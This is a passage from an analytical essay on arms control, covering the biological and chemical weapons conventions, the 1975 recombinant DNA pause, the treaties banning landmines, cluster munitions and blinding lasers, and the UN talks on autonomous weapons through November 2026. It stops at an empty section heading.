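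These revelations led to negotiations, beginning in 1995, to give the convention inspectors. By 2001 the chairman had a draft protocol of some 200 pages that provided for declarations of relevant laboratories, routine visits, and investigations on request. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The American negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. That September *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether anyone would notice. The government called these projects defensive, but they would have been awkward to show to inspectors. The United States had probably been complying with the ban, but its rejection of the protocol fits Coe and Vaynman's argument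 that states fear what inspections reveal.

The convention now has 189 members but still no independent body to verify compliance (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Its permanent staff is about four people. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. After its ninth meeting, in August 2026, the group had five days of negotiation left before it had to report to a conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Delegates had moved closer on a system for reviewing new science but were still far apart on whether states may refuse to sell each other biological materials and equipment. The group decides by consensus, so any single state can block a decision.

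The one remaining international procedure for investigating alleged attacks allows the UN secretary-general to send experts, under rules that date from 1989. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, called for a review of those rules, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Russia has argued before that the Security Council, where it has a veto, should control such investigations, so Western governments are unlikely to see the request as routine.

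### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

Chemical weapons had been a larger part of both superpowers' arsenals, and armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War and again in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja, many of them with gas. The attack and the photographs of its victims made a ban much more urgent.

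By then the superpowers had less use for the weapons. Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet planner who said that nuclear weapons had reduced chemical ones to "a secondary means of armed conflict", though the Soviet Union would not let the Americans get ahead. Gorbachev's government accepted inspections on demand in 1987, and in 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. American officials still did not want unlimited inspection, as in the missile talks. The solution was "managed access", which lets a site's owners cover equipment and switch off computers unrelated to chemical weapons if they find another way to satisfy the inspectors. Chemical manufacturers, who did not want the public to associate them with nerve gas, helped design and test the system. Scientists in the Pugwash network had discussed how to verify a chemical ban since the 1970s, and Meselson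 helped run a research programme that brought negotiators and experts together.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. It works in several steps:

- Each member declares its weapons and the factories that made them.
- Inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, check the declaration and watch the weapons being destroyed.
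- Civilian plants that handle listed chemicals report what they make and use, and receive routine visits.
- Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

Eight countries declared stocks of chemical weapons, totalling about 72,300 tonnes. Russia had the most, nearly 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Local campaigners had opposed burning the agents near their homes and persuaded Congress to pay for chemical neutralisation instead, which delayed the work but made it safer.

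Destroying declared weapons proved easier than stopping states from keeping or using undeclared ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it left part of its programme undeclared, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine, including at Douma in 2018, where 43 people died. Russia destroyed its declared stock in front of inspectors, but it had also developed the Novichok nerve agents, which it never declared. Britain holds Russian military intelligence officers responsible for using one in Salisbury in 2018, in an attack on a former spy that later killed a local woman. Another Novichok agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian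 troops, and the OPCW has found tear gas, which the treaty forbids as a weapon of war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches. Russia denies all of these allegations.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention withdrew Syria's voting rights and voted Russia off the executive council, but neither penalty changed much on the battlefield. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. Governments that suspected a violation may have feared that a search would find nothing, or that the accused country would demand one in return.

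Even so, comparing the two treaties shows that inspectors made a difference. They ensured that two enormous arsenals were destroyed as promised, and their reports on Syria gave other governments the kind of evidence they never had about Sverdlovsk. They could not find small quantities that a determined government had hidden, or punish that government afterwards. A similar body for biological weapons might have missed some of Biopreparat's laboratories. It would have had a better chance of detecting production plants and explosive test chambers, judging by what visitors saw in a few restricted days in 1991.

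### The pause on recombinant DNA

While Soviet scientists were promoting genetic engineering to their generals, American biologists voluntarily paused some of it. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria, which might then escape and spread. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

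In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the seven-month pause with precautions that rose with the estimated risk. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to defer a few of the most dangerous experiments. The American government turned the scheme into guidelines in June 1976, though these bound only the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

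Keeping biological warfare off the agenda helped the organisers reach agreement. It also helped that the scientists controlled the work, few people outside the laboratories wanted it urgently, and a pause of a few months was a small sacrifice. Physicists had failed to reach a similar agreement in 1939 because Joliot refused. But the biologists' promise covered only researchers who took part, and Soviet biologists, some of whom attended the meeting, worked for a government that had already decided to use the technique for weapons.

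### Restraint, influence and duration

The United States stopped developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, and there is no good evidence that it has resumed in the 57 years since. It still does defensive research that can look much like the forbidden kind. The Soviet Union did not restrain its weapons program for at least the convention's first 17 years, and Russia's position has been uncertain since. The chemical ban got rid of the large stocks that armies would need for a major war, but it has not stopped governments from using small amounts against rebels, exiles and soldiers in trenches. The DNA moratorium delayed a few experiments for less than a year.

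Advocates probably determined when Nixon acted and how completely. Without McCarthy's questions and the dead sheep, Laird would have had less reason to ask for a review, and without Meselson and his colleagues the result might have been a smaller programme that kept its toxins. But officials thought they could give up biological weapons without much military loss. When the same campaign opposed chemical weapons, which commanders valued, it got only a promise not to use nerve gas first. Chemical disarmament came only as the Cold War was ending, and the experts' main contribution then was a way to inspect factories without exposing everything inside them.

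In the Soviet Union, the scientists with access to the leadership wanted the weapons programme to grow because it would pay for their research. Networks of experts can argue for building as easily as for holding back, and these scientists were lobbying a government that had no free press or elected legislature to ask what the programme was for.

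## Landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

In October 1995, diplomats at a UN conference in Vienna banned blinding laser weapons but could not agree on tighter limits for landmines. The conference decided by consensus, and many armies depended on mines while none depended on blinding lasers. Opponents of mines then left the UN forum and helped write a separate treaty. Most of the world's governments joined it, though the United States, Russia and China never did. No member left for more than 26 years, but in 2025 five members that border Russia announced they were leaving, and Ukraine said it had suspended the treaty.

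### A treaty outside the UN forum

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or trips its wire. It harms soldiers and farmers alike, and it can stay live for decades after a war. Six non-governmental groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Several of them fitted artificial limbs or cleared mines in countries such as Cambodia, so they had seen the injuries firsthand. They also brought survivors to diplomatic meetings. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, later accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf.

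This testimony drew attention to what mines did to civilians after a war, but governments still wanted to know whether their armies needed mines. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, which found that mines had rarely affected the outcome. Fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly urged President Clinton to support a ban. The campaign could therefore cite military opinion when it argued against the Pentagon.

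The UN talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. They ended in May 1996 with a rule that let armies keep using mines that metal detectors could find, as long as the mines either destroyed themselves or lay inside marked and fenced areas. That October, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he invited governments to return in 14 months to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Canada then worked with the campaigners and with a group of small and middle powers that already supported a ban.

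The final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got them. The other governments refused, and Clinton declined to sign. The two-thirds rule let the treaty go ahead without meeting the demands of unwilling states, but those states remained outside it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons later hoped to repeat the method, but in November 2026 they were still waiting on the old UN forum. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the forum agreed to two more years of work without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

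Representatives of 122 countries signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999. Its members promise never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines. The treaty has no inspectors, so the campaign's own researchers do much of the checking and publish an annual report called *Landmine Monitor*.

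The Nobel committee called the treaty largely the result of the campaigners' work. That credit seems fair, since Canada and its partners adopted the campaign's demand for a ban without exceptions and kept to it when their most powerful ally objected. Most of them were giving up a weapon they hardly used. Canada, for example, had only 92,551 mines to destroy.

### Results among members and non-members

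The mine ban treaty peaked at 166 members in 2025 and now has 162. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Global Rift, citing *Landmine Monitor*, reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines in 94 countries. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

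Casualty figures are harder to interpret. In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. *Landmine Monitor* counts only recorded cases and includes those caused by other abandoned explosives, so its totals cannot be compared with that estimate. It recorded 7,093 casualties in 2020, about 4,700 in 2022 and 6,929 in 2025, according to The Insider, a Russian outlet. Civilians made up at least 84 per cent of the 2025 total. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar the army and its opponents both lay mines, and in Syria refugees are returning to contaminated land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

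Some evidence suggests that the ban also changed the conduct of states that never joined. Human Rights Watch (2024), one of the campaign's founders, credits the treaty with a fall in mine production and a "virtual end" to transfers between countries. Members had promised both, but several non-members, including the United States, Russia and China, also announced limits on exports. The United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2020s, in Afghanistan in 2002.

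The treaty was only part of the reason for this. Congress halted American mine exports in 1992, five years before the Ottawa signing, after a campaign led by Senator Patrick Leahy. The United States also had little use for minefields in the wars it fought in those years, because it was usually attacking and controlled the air. Russia and Myanmar, which thought they needed mines, kept laying them.

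American restraint has also weakened. In November 2024 the Biden administration decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and landmine survivors protested at a treaty conference in Cambodia that month. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on American use. American forces may have scattered mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to *Landmine Monitor* findings quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines, but the system that scatters them normally scatters anti-personnel mines too.

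### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Those that fail to explode remain on the ground and act like landmines. After Israel used large numbers of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, Norway began negotiating a ban outside the UN forum, on the Ottawa model. According to CNAS, the landmine ban probably made this one possible.

Several governments wanted exemptions for cluster munition models they considered reliable. In response, campaigners asked them to prove that any given model was accurate and reliable enough to spare civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In Lebanon, the aid group Norwegian People's Aid had found that around 10 per cent of the small bombs failed to explode on impact, and that a quarter of those with a self-destruct device did not work as intended. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions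 in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and Vanuatu became its 112th member in September 2025.

The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. ThePrint reports that the United States sent Ukraine at least seven shipments of cluster munitions between July 2023 and October 2024, some of them apparently through Germany, which is a member. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026).

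In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Israel has not joined the treaty banning these weapons, but it had seemed to be changing its conduct when it said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. If stigma had discouraged Israeli production, it stopped doing so once there was a buyer.

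### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

A laser can burn the retina of a soldier a kilometre or more away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross then held several expert meetings. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published evidence that the American armed forces were developing several lasers that could blind people. A Chinese company was offering such a laser for sale. The Pentagon had opposed a ban, but in September 1995 it renounced lasers designed to blind permanently, and the Vienna conference adopted a protocol banning them on 13 October. The protocol came into force in 1998 and now has more than 100 members, including the United States, Russia and China.

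The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not developing or storing them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage enemy sensors, even if these lasers sometimes blind someone by accident.

No state is known to have used a banned laser in battle, and the weapon's low military value is the main reason. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and goggles can block a laser whose wavelength the enemy knows. Commanders also had reason to fear that cheap blinding lasers would spread and be used against their own pilots.

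Armies also had a substitute in "dazzlers", which blind a person only temporarily. The protocol permits them, and CNAS points out that they can put an enemy out of action much as blinding lasers do. Negotiators could therefore draw a simple line at permanent blindness, although a dazzler can also injure an eye at close range. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese forces in Djibouti of pointing lasers at its aircraft and slightly injuring two pilots. But the rule depends on what the weapon was designed to do, which is easier to settle than whether each use was careful enough.

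The timing also helped, because few officers had trained with blinding lasers and no war plan relied on them. The advocates did achieve something, since the Pentagon gave up a weapon it was close to producing. But the army lost little by giving it up, and the advocates were working in a forum where one determined government could have stopped them.

### Russia's neighbours leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland, which shares a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, followed in April. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, described Russia as a long-term threat. The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in December 2025 for the three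 Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February for Poland.

Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, becoming the first country to do so and giving itself the option of using the weapons. It cited changed security needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although it had never made or used cluster munitions, according to James Madison University's *Lithuania's Departure from CCM Sparks Concern* (2024).

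Of the countries that have left the landmine treaty, Poland has gone furthest. Days after its exit, it announced plans to acquire 14.7 million anti-personnel mines, equal to more than a quarter of all the mines the treaty's members have destroyed. Production could begin by the end of 2026. Polish officials have raised the possibility of laying the mines along the country's borders and selling them to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

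Finland plans to spend about €100 million on a million mines and wants to produce them domestically by 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* reports that Lithuania has discussed production with Poland and Ukraine, and that Latvia hopes to pay for mines with EU money. None of the five states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty appears in *Landmine Monitor*'s 2026 list of states that had recently used mines. In October, the ICBL told world leaders that Poland and Finland could still call off their plans to make and use mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026).

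A state's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after it gives notice, but if the state is at war by then, it has to wait until the war ends. Ukraine, already at war with Russia, instead declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave Russia an advantage over a country that had renounced them. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped from drones. The rule against leaving in wartime was meant to hold states to the ban when they were most tempted to break it, but it also gives a state that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

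### How much the withdrawals damaged the ban

One reading is that the norm broke as soon as states felt threatened. Seven members of the treaty bordered Russia, not counting its ally Belarus. Five have left, a sixth claims to have suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts its obligations in full. These governments were in the worst position in the two-state example, where one state holds back while its rival does not. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, after years of hesitation, and stayed for less than 14 years.

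The ICBL's director, Tamar Gabelnick, replies that the exits "do not define the treaty". Three countries joined while the five were leaving. Two of them, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, have no land borders, but Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. The ban also still makes mines harder to get. Many of Finland's preferred suppliers are barred from selling it mines because they remain in the treaty, and a country that has destroyed its stock needs time to rebuild it. Finland does not expect to have domestic production until about three years after it announced its exit.

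The first reading fits the evidence better for any state that expects an invasion. The treaty's 162 remaining members are weaker evidence of a strong norm than their number suggests, because few of them border a country with a large, hostile army. States that leave still face consequences, but a government planning to buy nearly 15 million mines evidently considers them acceptable. The four governments that acted together also shared the criticism.

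It is unclear how much these states will gain. Gabelnick asks how mines can protect anyone from drones. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says nobody presented data during Poland's withdrawal showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. But deep Russian minefields did a great deal to halt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, though they combined anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines with trenches, artillery and drones. In the 1990s, when few Europeans expected a land war, retired generals could plausibly say that armies hardly needed mines. Officials who watched the war in Ukraine judged otherwise and found the case for the ban weaker, even though mines were as cruel as before.

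### What the three bans achieved

Members of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties gave up developing, making, storing and using the weapons, and destroyed tens of millions they already had. The laser protocol stopped governments from using or selling a weapon that few of them wanted. Outside the treaties, the clearest change was that the trade in mines nearly disappeared, until the United States decided to supply them to Ukraine.

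Advocates had more influence over the landmine treaty than over any earlier agreement on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They wrote the demand, found governments to adopt it and then monitored compliance. They still needed Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, who had the authority to invite states to sign. Canada could take that risk because its army had little use for mines and the United States would still defend it.

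The landmine treaty went more than 26 years without a withdrawal, and the cluster munitions treaty, which came into force in 2010, went almost 15. The laser protocol has lasted 31 years since its adoption, but no member has faced an enemy that gained an advantage from blinding lasers.

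## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so the person who launches it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Since 2013 campaigners have asked governments to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. They took the demand to the UN forum that had banned blinding lasers, and more than 150 states have voted for resolutions that support new rules. In November 2026 the forum agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument that may be voluntary.

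### How the issue reached the UN

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army adopted them. The following April it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Jody Williams, who had shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign to ban landmines, helped start it. In May Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked governments to halt the testing, production and use of such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

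In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, and three such meetings took place between 2014 and 2016. In 2015 thousands of AI researchers supported the campaign by signing an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. They warned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no costly or rare materials and would therefore spread quickly to warlords and terrorists.

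At the CCW's review conference in December 2016, the committee on new protocols dealt almost exclusively with autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2017). The conference set up a standing group of governmental experts, open to all members. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. These nonbinding principles affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

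The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) attracted campaigners because it had already banned blinding lasers and because the main military powers were members. But its consensus rule let any one of those powers block a ban on autonomous weapons.

### The consensus rule in practice

The rule applies to procedure as well as treaties. At the December 2021 review conference, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding measures (The Japan Times, 2021). Sixteen states, including Germany and Finland, expressed deep disappointment with the expert group's results in a joint statement (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021).

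In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual CCW meeting unless the other members restricted what observers could do, so the delegates met informally instead (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Campaigners attend as observers, so one government's power to block decisions can limit their access as well as defeat their proposals. Members later seemed to have trouble finding a delegation willing to chair the 2026 review conference. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, thought this unsurprising after the procedural blocking at earlier meetings.

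Campaigners therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where states decide by majority vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, with 164 states in favour and five against, including Russia and India. The committee passed further resolutions with 161 votes in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The United States, which had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, joined Russia in opposing the 2025 resolution. The number of votes in favour rose to 163 in October 2026.

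The number of supporters hardly changed, but the demand became stronger. The 2025 resolution called on CCW members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2026 resolution called for states to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News. These resolutions have no legal force, and most of the states supporting them don't make autonomous weapons. They were useful to campaigners mainly as a threat to move the issue out of the CCW.

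Russia's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that the resolution was meant to undermine the experts in Geneva, whom he called the "only and best forum", according to the UN record. That same month the CCW gave its experts a mandate running to 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that the long mandate was partly a way to keep the General Assembly from acting. Both sides seem to have understood that the choice of forum would largely decide the result.

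### The experts' report of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. He wrote a draft and revised it after each session, so governments argued over particular sentences instead of repeating their general positions. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on his text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

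He described the contents to CCW members the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the laws of war apply to it. It requires human judgement and control, and specifies how people are to exercise them. Users must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in the circumstances where they mean to use it. The report also covers reducing risks during a weapon's design and use, and responsibility when something goes wrong.

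Reaching consensus required concessions. Austria's delegate said at the same session that a few delegations had introduced late changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners complained that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened the text during the final week, and that it did not address weapons designed to strike people. The Red Cross wants an outright ban on such weapons and on any whose effects cannot be predicted. It would allow others within limits, such as restrictions on the types of target.

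Russia accepted the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate agreed that humans should control these weapons but said each state should decide how. Under that interpretation, each government could judge for itself whether it was following the agreed wording.

### The Seventh Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

More than 120 states attended the conference in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement, and in his opening message he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. They aimed to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour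 of a binding instrument, and the Guardian put the number above 100.

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the agenda and disputed the rights of observers. It kept out the European Union, among others, and delegates again talked informally to get around its veto (Stanciuc 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, citing Politico and NPR). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president of the conference in a rare protest against the exclusion of states that had not joined the convention.

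Reports differ on who else resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel joined the United States in resisting them, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, five years after it joined the statement of disappointment. The Guardian, as retold in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, counts France and Germany among the opponents. It also reports that China, Iran, and European and NATO states, including Ukraine, supported or were open to a new protocol. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia obstructed in bad faith, whereas the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but it would not commit to a treaty.

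A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their position in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. At about 4:30 on Saturday morning the conference adopted a mandate for the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under the laws of war. They have two years, will report in 2028, and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate".

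Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the result a "significant achievement". Nakamitsu said that a binding instrument was still possible, though she admitted that people could take a pessimistic view of the result. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had settled for a 14th year of talks while the weapons enabled atrocities, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

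The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. Between 2024 and 2026 the experts were to formulate elements that an instrument might contain, and now they are to write the instrument. Every word still needs unanimous consent, as would a decision to make the instrument binding. Russia, which spent the week preventing formal negotiations, could block either without changing its position.

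### What armies fielded meanwhile

Some autonomous weapons are older than the campaign. Israel's Harpy, which entered service in the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source without an operator approving the individual attack. Several armies bought it, including China's and Turkey's. Navies have long used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because sailors react too slowly.

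The war in Ukraine made autonomy much more valuable. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and the signal is often weakest as the drone approaches its target. Many drones there now have software that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the pilot has already chosen the target, the software only steers, and most definitions would not count the drone as an autonomous weapon. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercial computing module with an American chip. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but the parts it describes are easy to buy.

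Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a given attack a human controlled. UN investigators reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone used in Libya the year before had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator, but they did not establish that it had chosen its own victims. In Sudan, drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties that a UN report counted for the first half of 2026. That figure combines semi-autonomous and piloted drones. Activists cited in an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times say that drones able to strike independently have been used, though not widely.

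Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have also used AI to find targets at great speed. When a person makes the final decision, such systems fall outside the Geneva talks, even if that person has only seconds to check each recommendation.

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive neither requires a person to approve each strike nor prohibits any class of autonomous weapon. It is weak evidence of the campaign's influence because the Pentagon first issued it five months before the campaign's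 launch. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition was so narrow that it covered only weapons that could not be switched off. Few generals would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would barely restrict China.

### Whether delay decided the matter

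Campaigners argue that while states discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW, armies were deciding to adopt them. The Red Cross compares the weapons with blinding lasers in ICRC (2026) and urges states to act before autonomous weapons spread, arguing that controlling them afterwards will be far harder. The record since 2013 partly supports this. Few armies had a large stake in the weapons in the campaign's first years, but by 2026 companies and military commands had formed around them. Germany's change of tone after 2021 would fit this explanation, but its fear of Russia could also account for the change.

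A faster forum might still not have produced a treaty that held. American and Russian officials opposed a ban before the drone war began. Armies had lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but an autonomous drone can keep going when its link fails, which a piloted drone can't. Even if Ukraine and its neighbours had joined a strict ban in 2016, they would have faced the same pressure that drove several of them out of the landmine treaty. An early treaty might have delayed the weapons in countries at peace, but it would probably not have kept them out of Ukraine.

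### Whether the text on human control could still bind

Those who welcomed the November result point out that governments now share a description of the weapon and a requirement for human control, both of which Russia and the United States accepted in September. States could turn the text into a protocol within the CCW, or use it as the basis of a treaty among willing states outside it. Army lawyers might also use it when they review new weapons, even if it never becomes law. Arms control often takes longer than its supporters hope, and talks on the chemical weapons ban went on for decades before political conditions changed.

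The text's weakness is its key term, "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The experts spent much of their time on this phrase, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details* (2025) describes it as a matter of technical debate. A commander who activates a hundred drones over a defined area for an hour might claim to have exercised judgement, and so might a pilot who confirms each target on a screen. A rule that accepts both claims would change little, while one that rejects the commander's would prohibit what some armies most want.

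Checking compliance would be hard even with a strict rule, because a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Inspectors might learn something from wrecks or stored records of attacks, but no government has agreed to hand those over. Without such evidence, a state that kept the rule would have to trust its enemy's claim to be keeping it too.

### Whether a treaty without the producers would help

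The remaining option is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines and cluster munitions did. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, thought the conditions for this existed as early as 2021. A majority in the General Assembly could open negotiations that Russia could not stop. Supporters can argue that the landmine treaty changed the conduct of some states that never signed it. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also refuse to sell them or their specialised components. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build such weapons, so tighter control over sales would help even if the major armies ignored the treaty.

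The comparison with landmines is not encouraging, because the main producers value autonomous weapons far more than most signatories of the mine ban valued mines. The United States, Russia and Israel would stay out of a binding treaty, and South Korea and Turkey probably would too. Of the seven states that led the effort in November, only Belgium belongs to NATO, and none is a leading maker of military drones. A treaty among such states would mostly bind governments that weren't going to build the weapons. It could also make a later agreement harder if the producers dismissed the subject as closed.

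A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects than a broader one. Armies mostly want autonomy to destroy vehicles, radars and other drones, which sensors can recognise more reliably than they can tell a soldier from a civilian. Producers would therefore lose less by accepting the narrower ban, and a breach would be easier to describe to the public. But small drones in Ukraine chase individual soldiers every day, so armies have a growing reason to want autonomy against people too. Nobody has shown that the main producers would accept the narrower ban.

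### Influence without restraint

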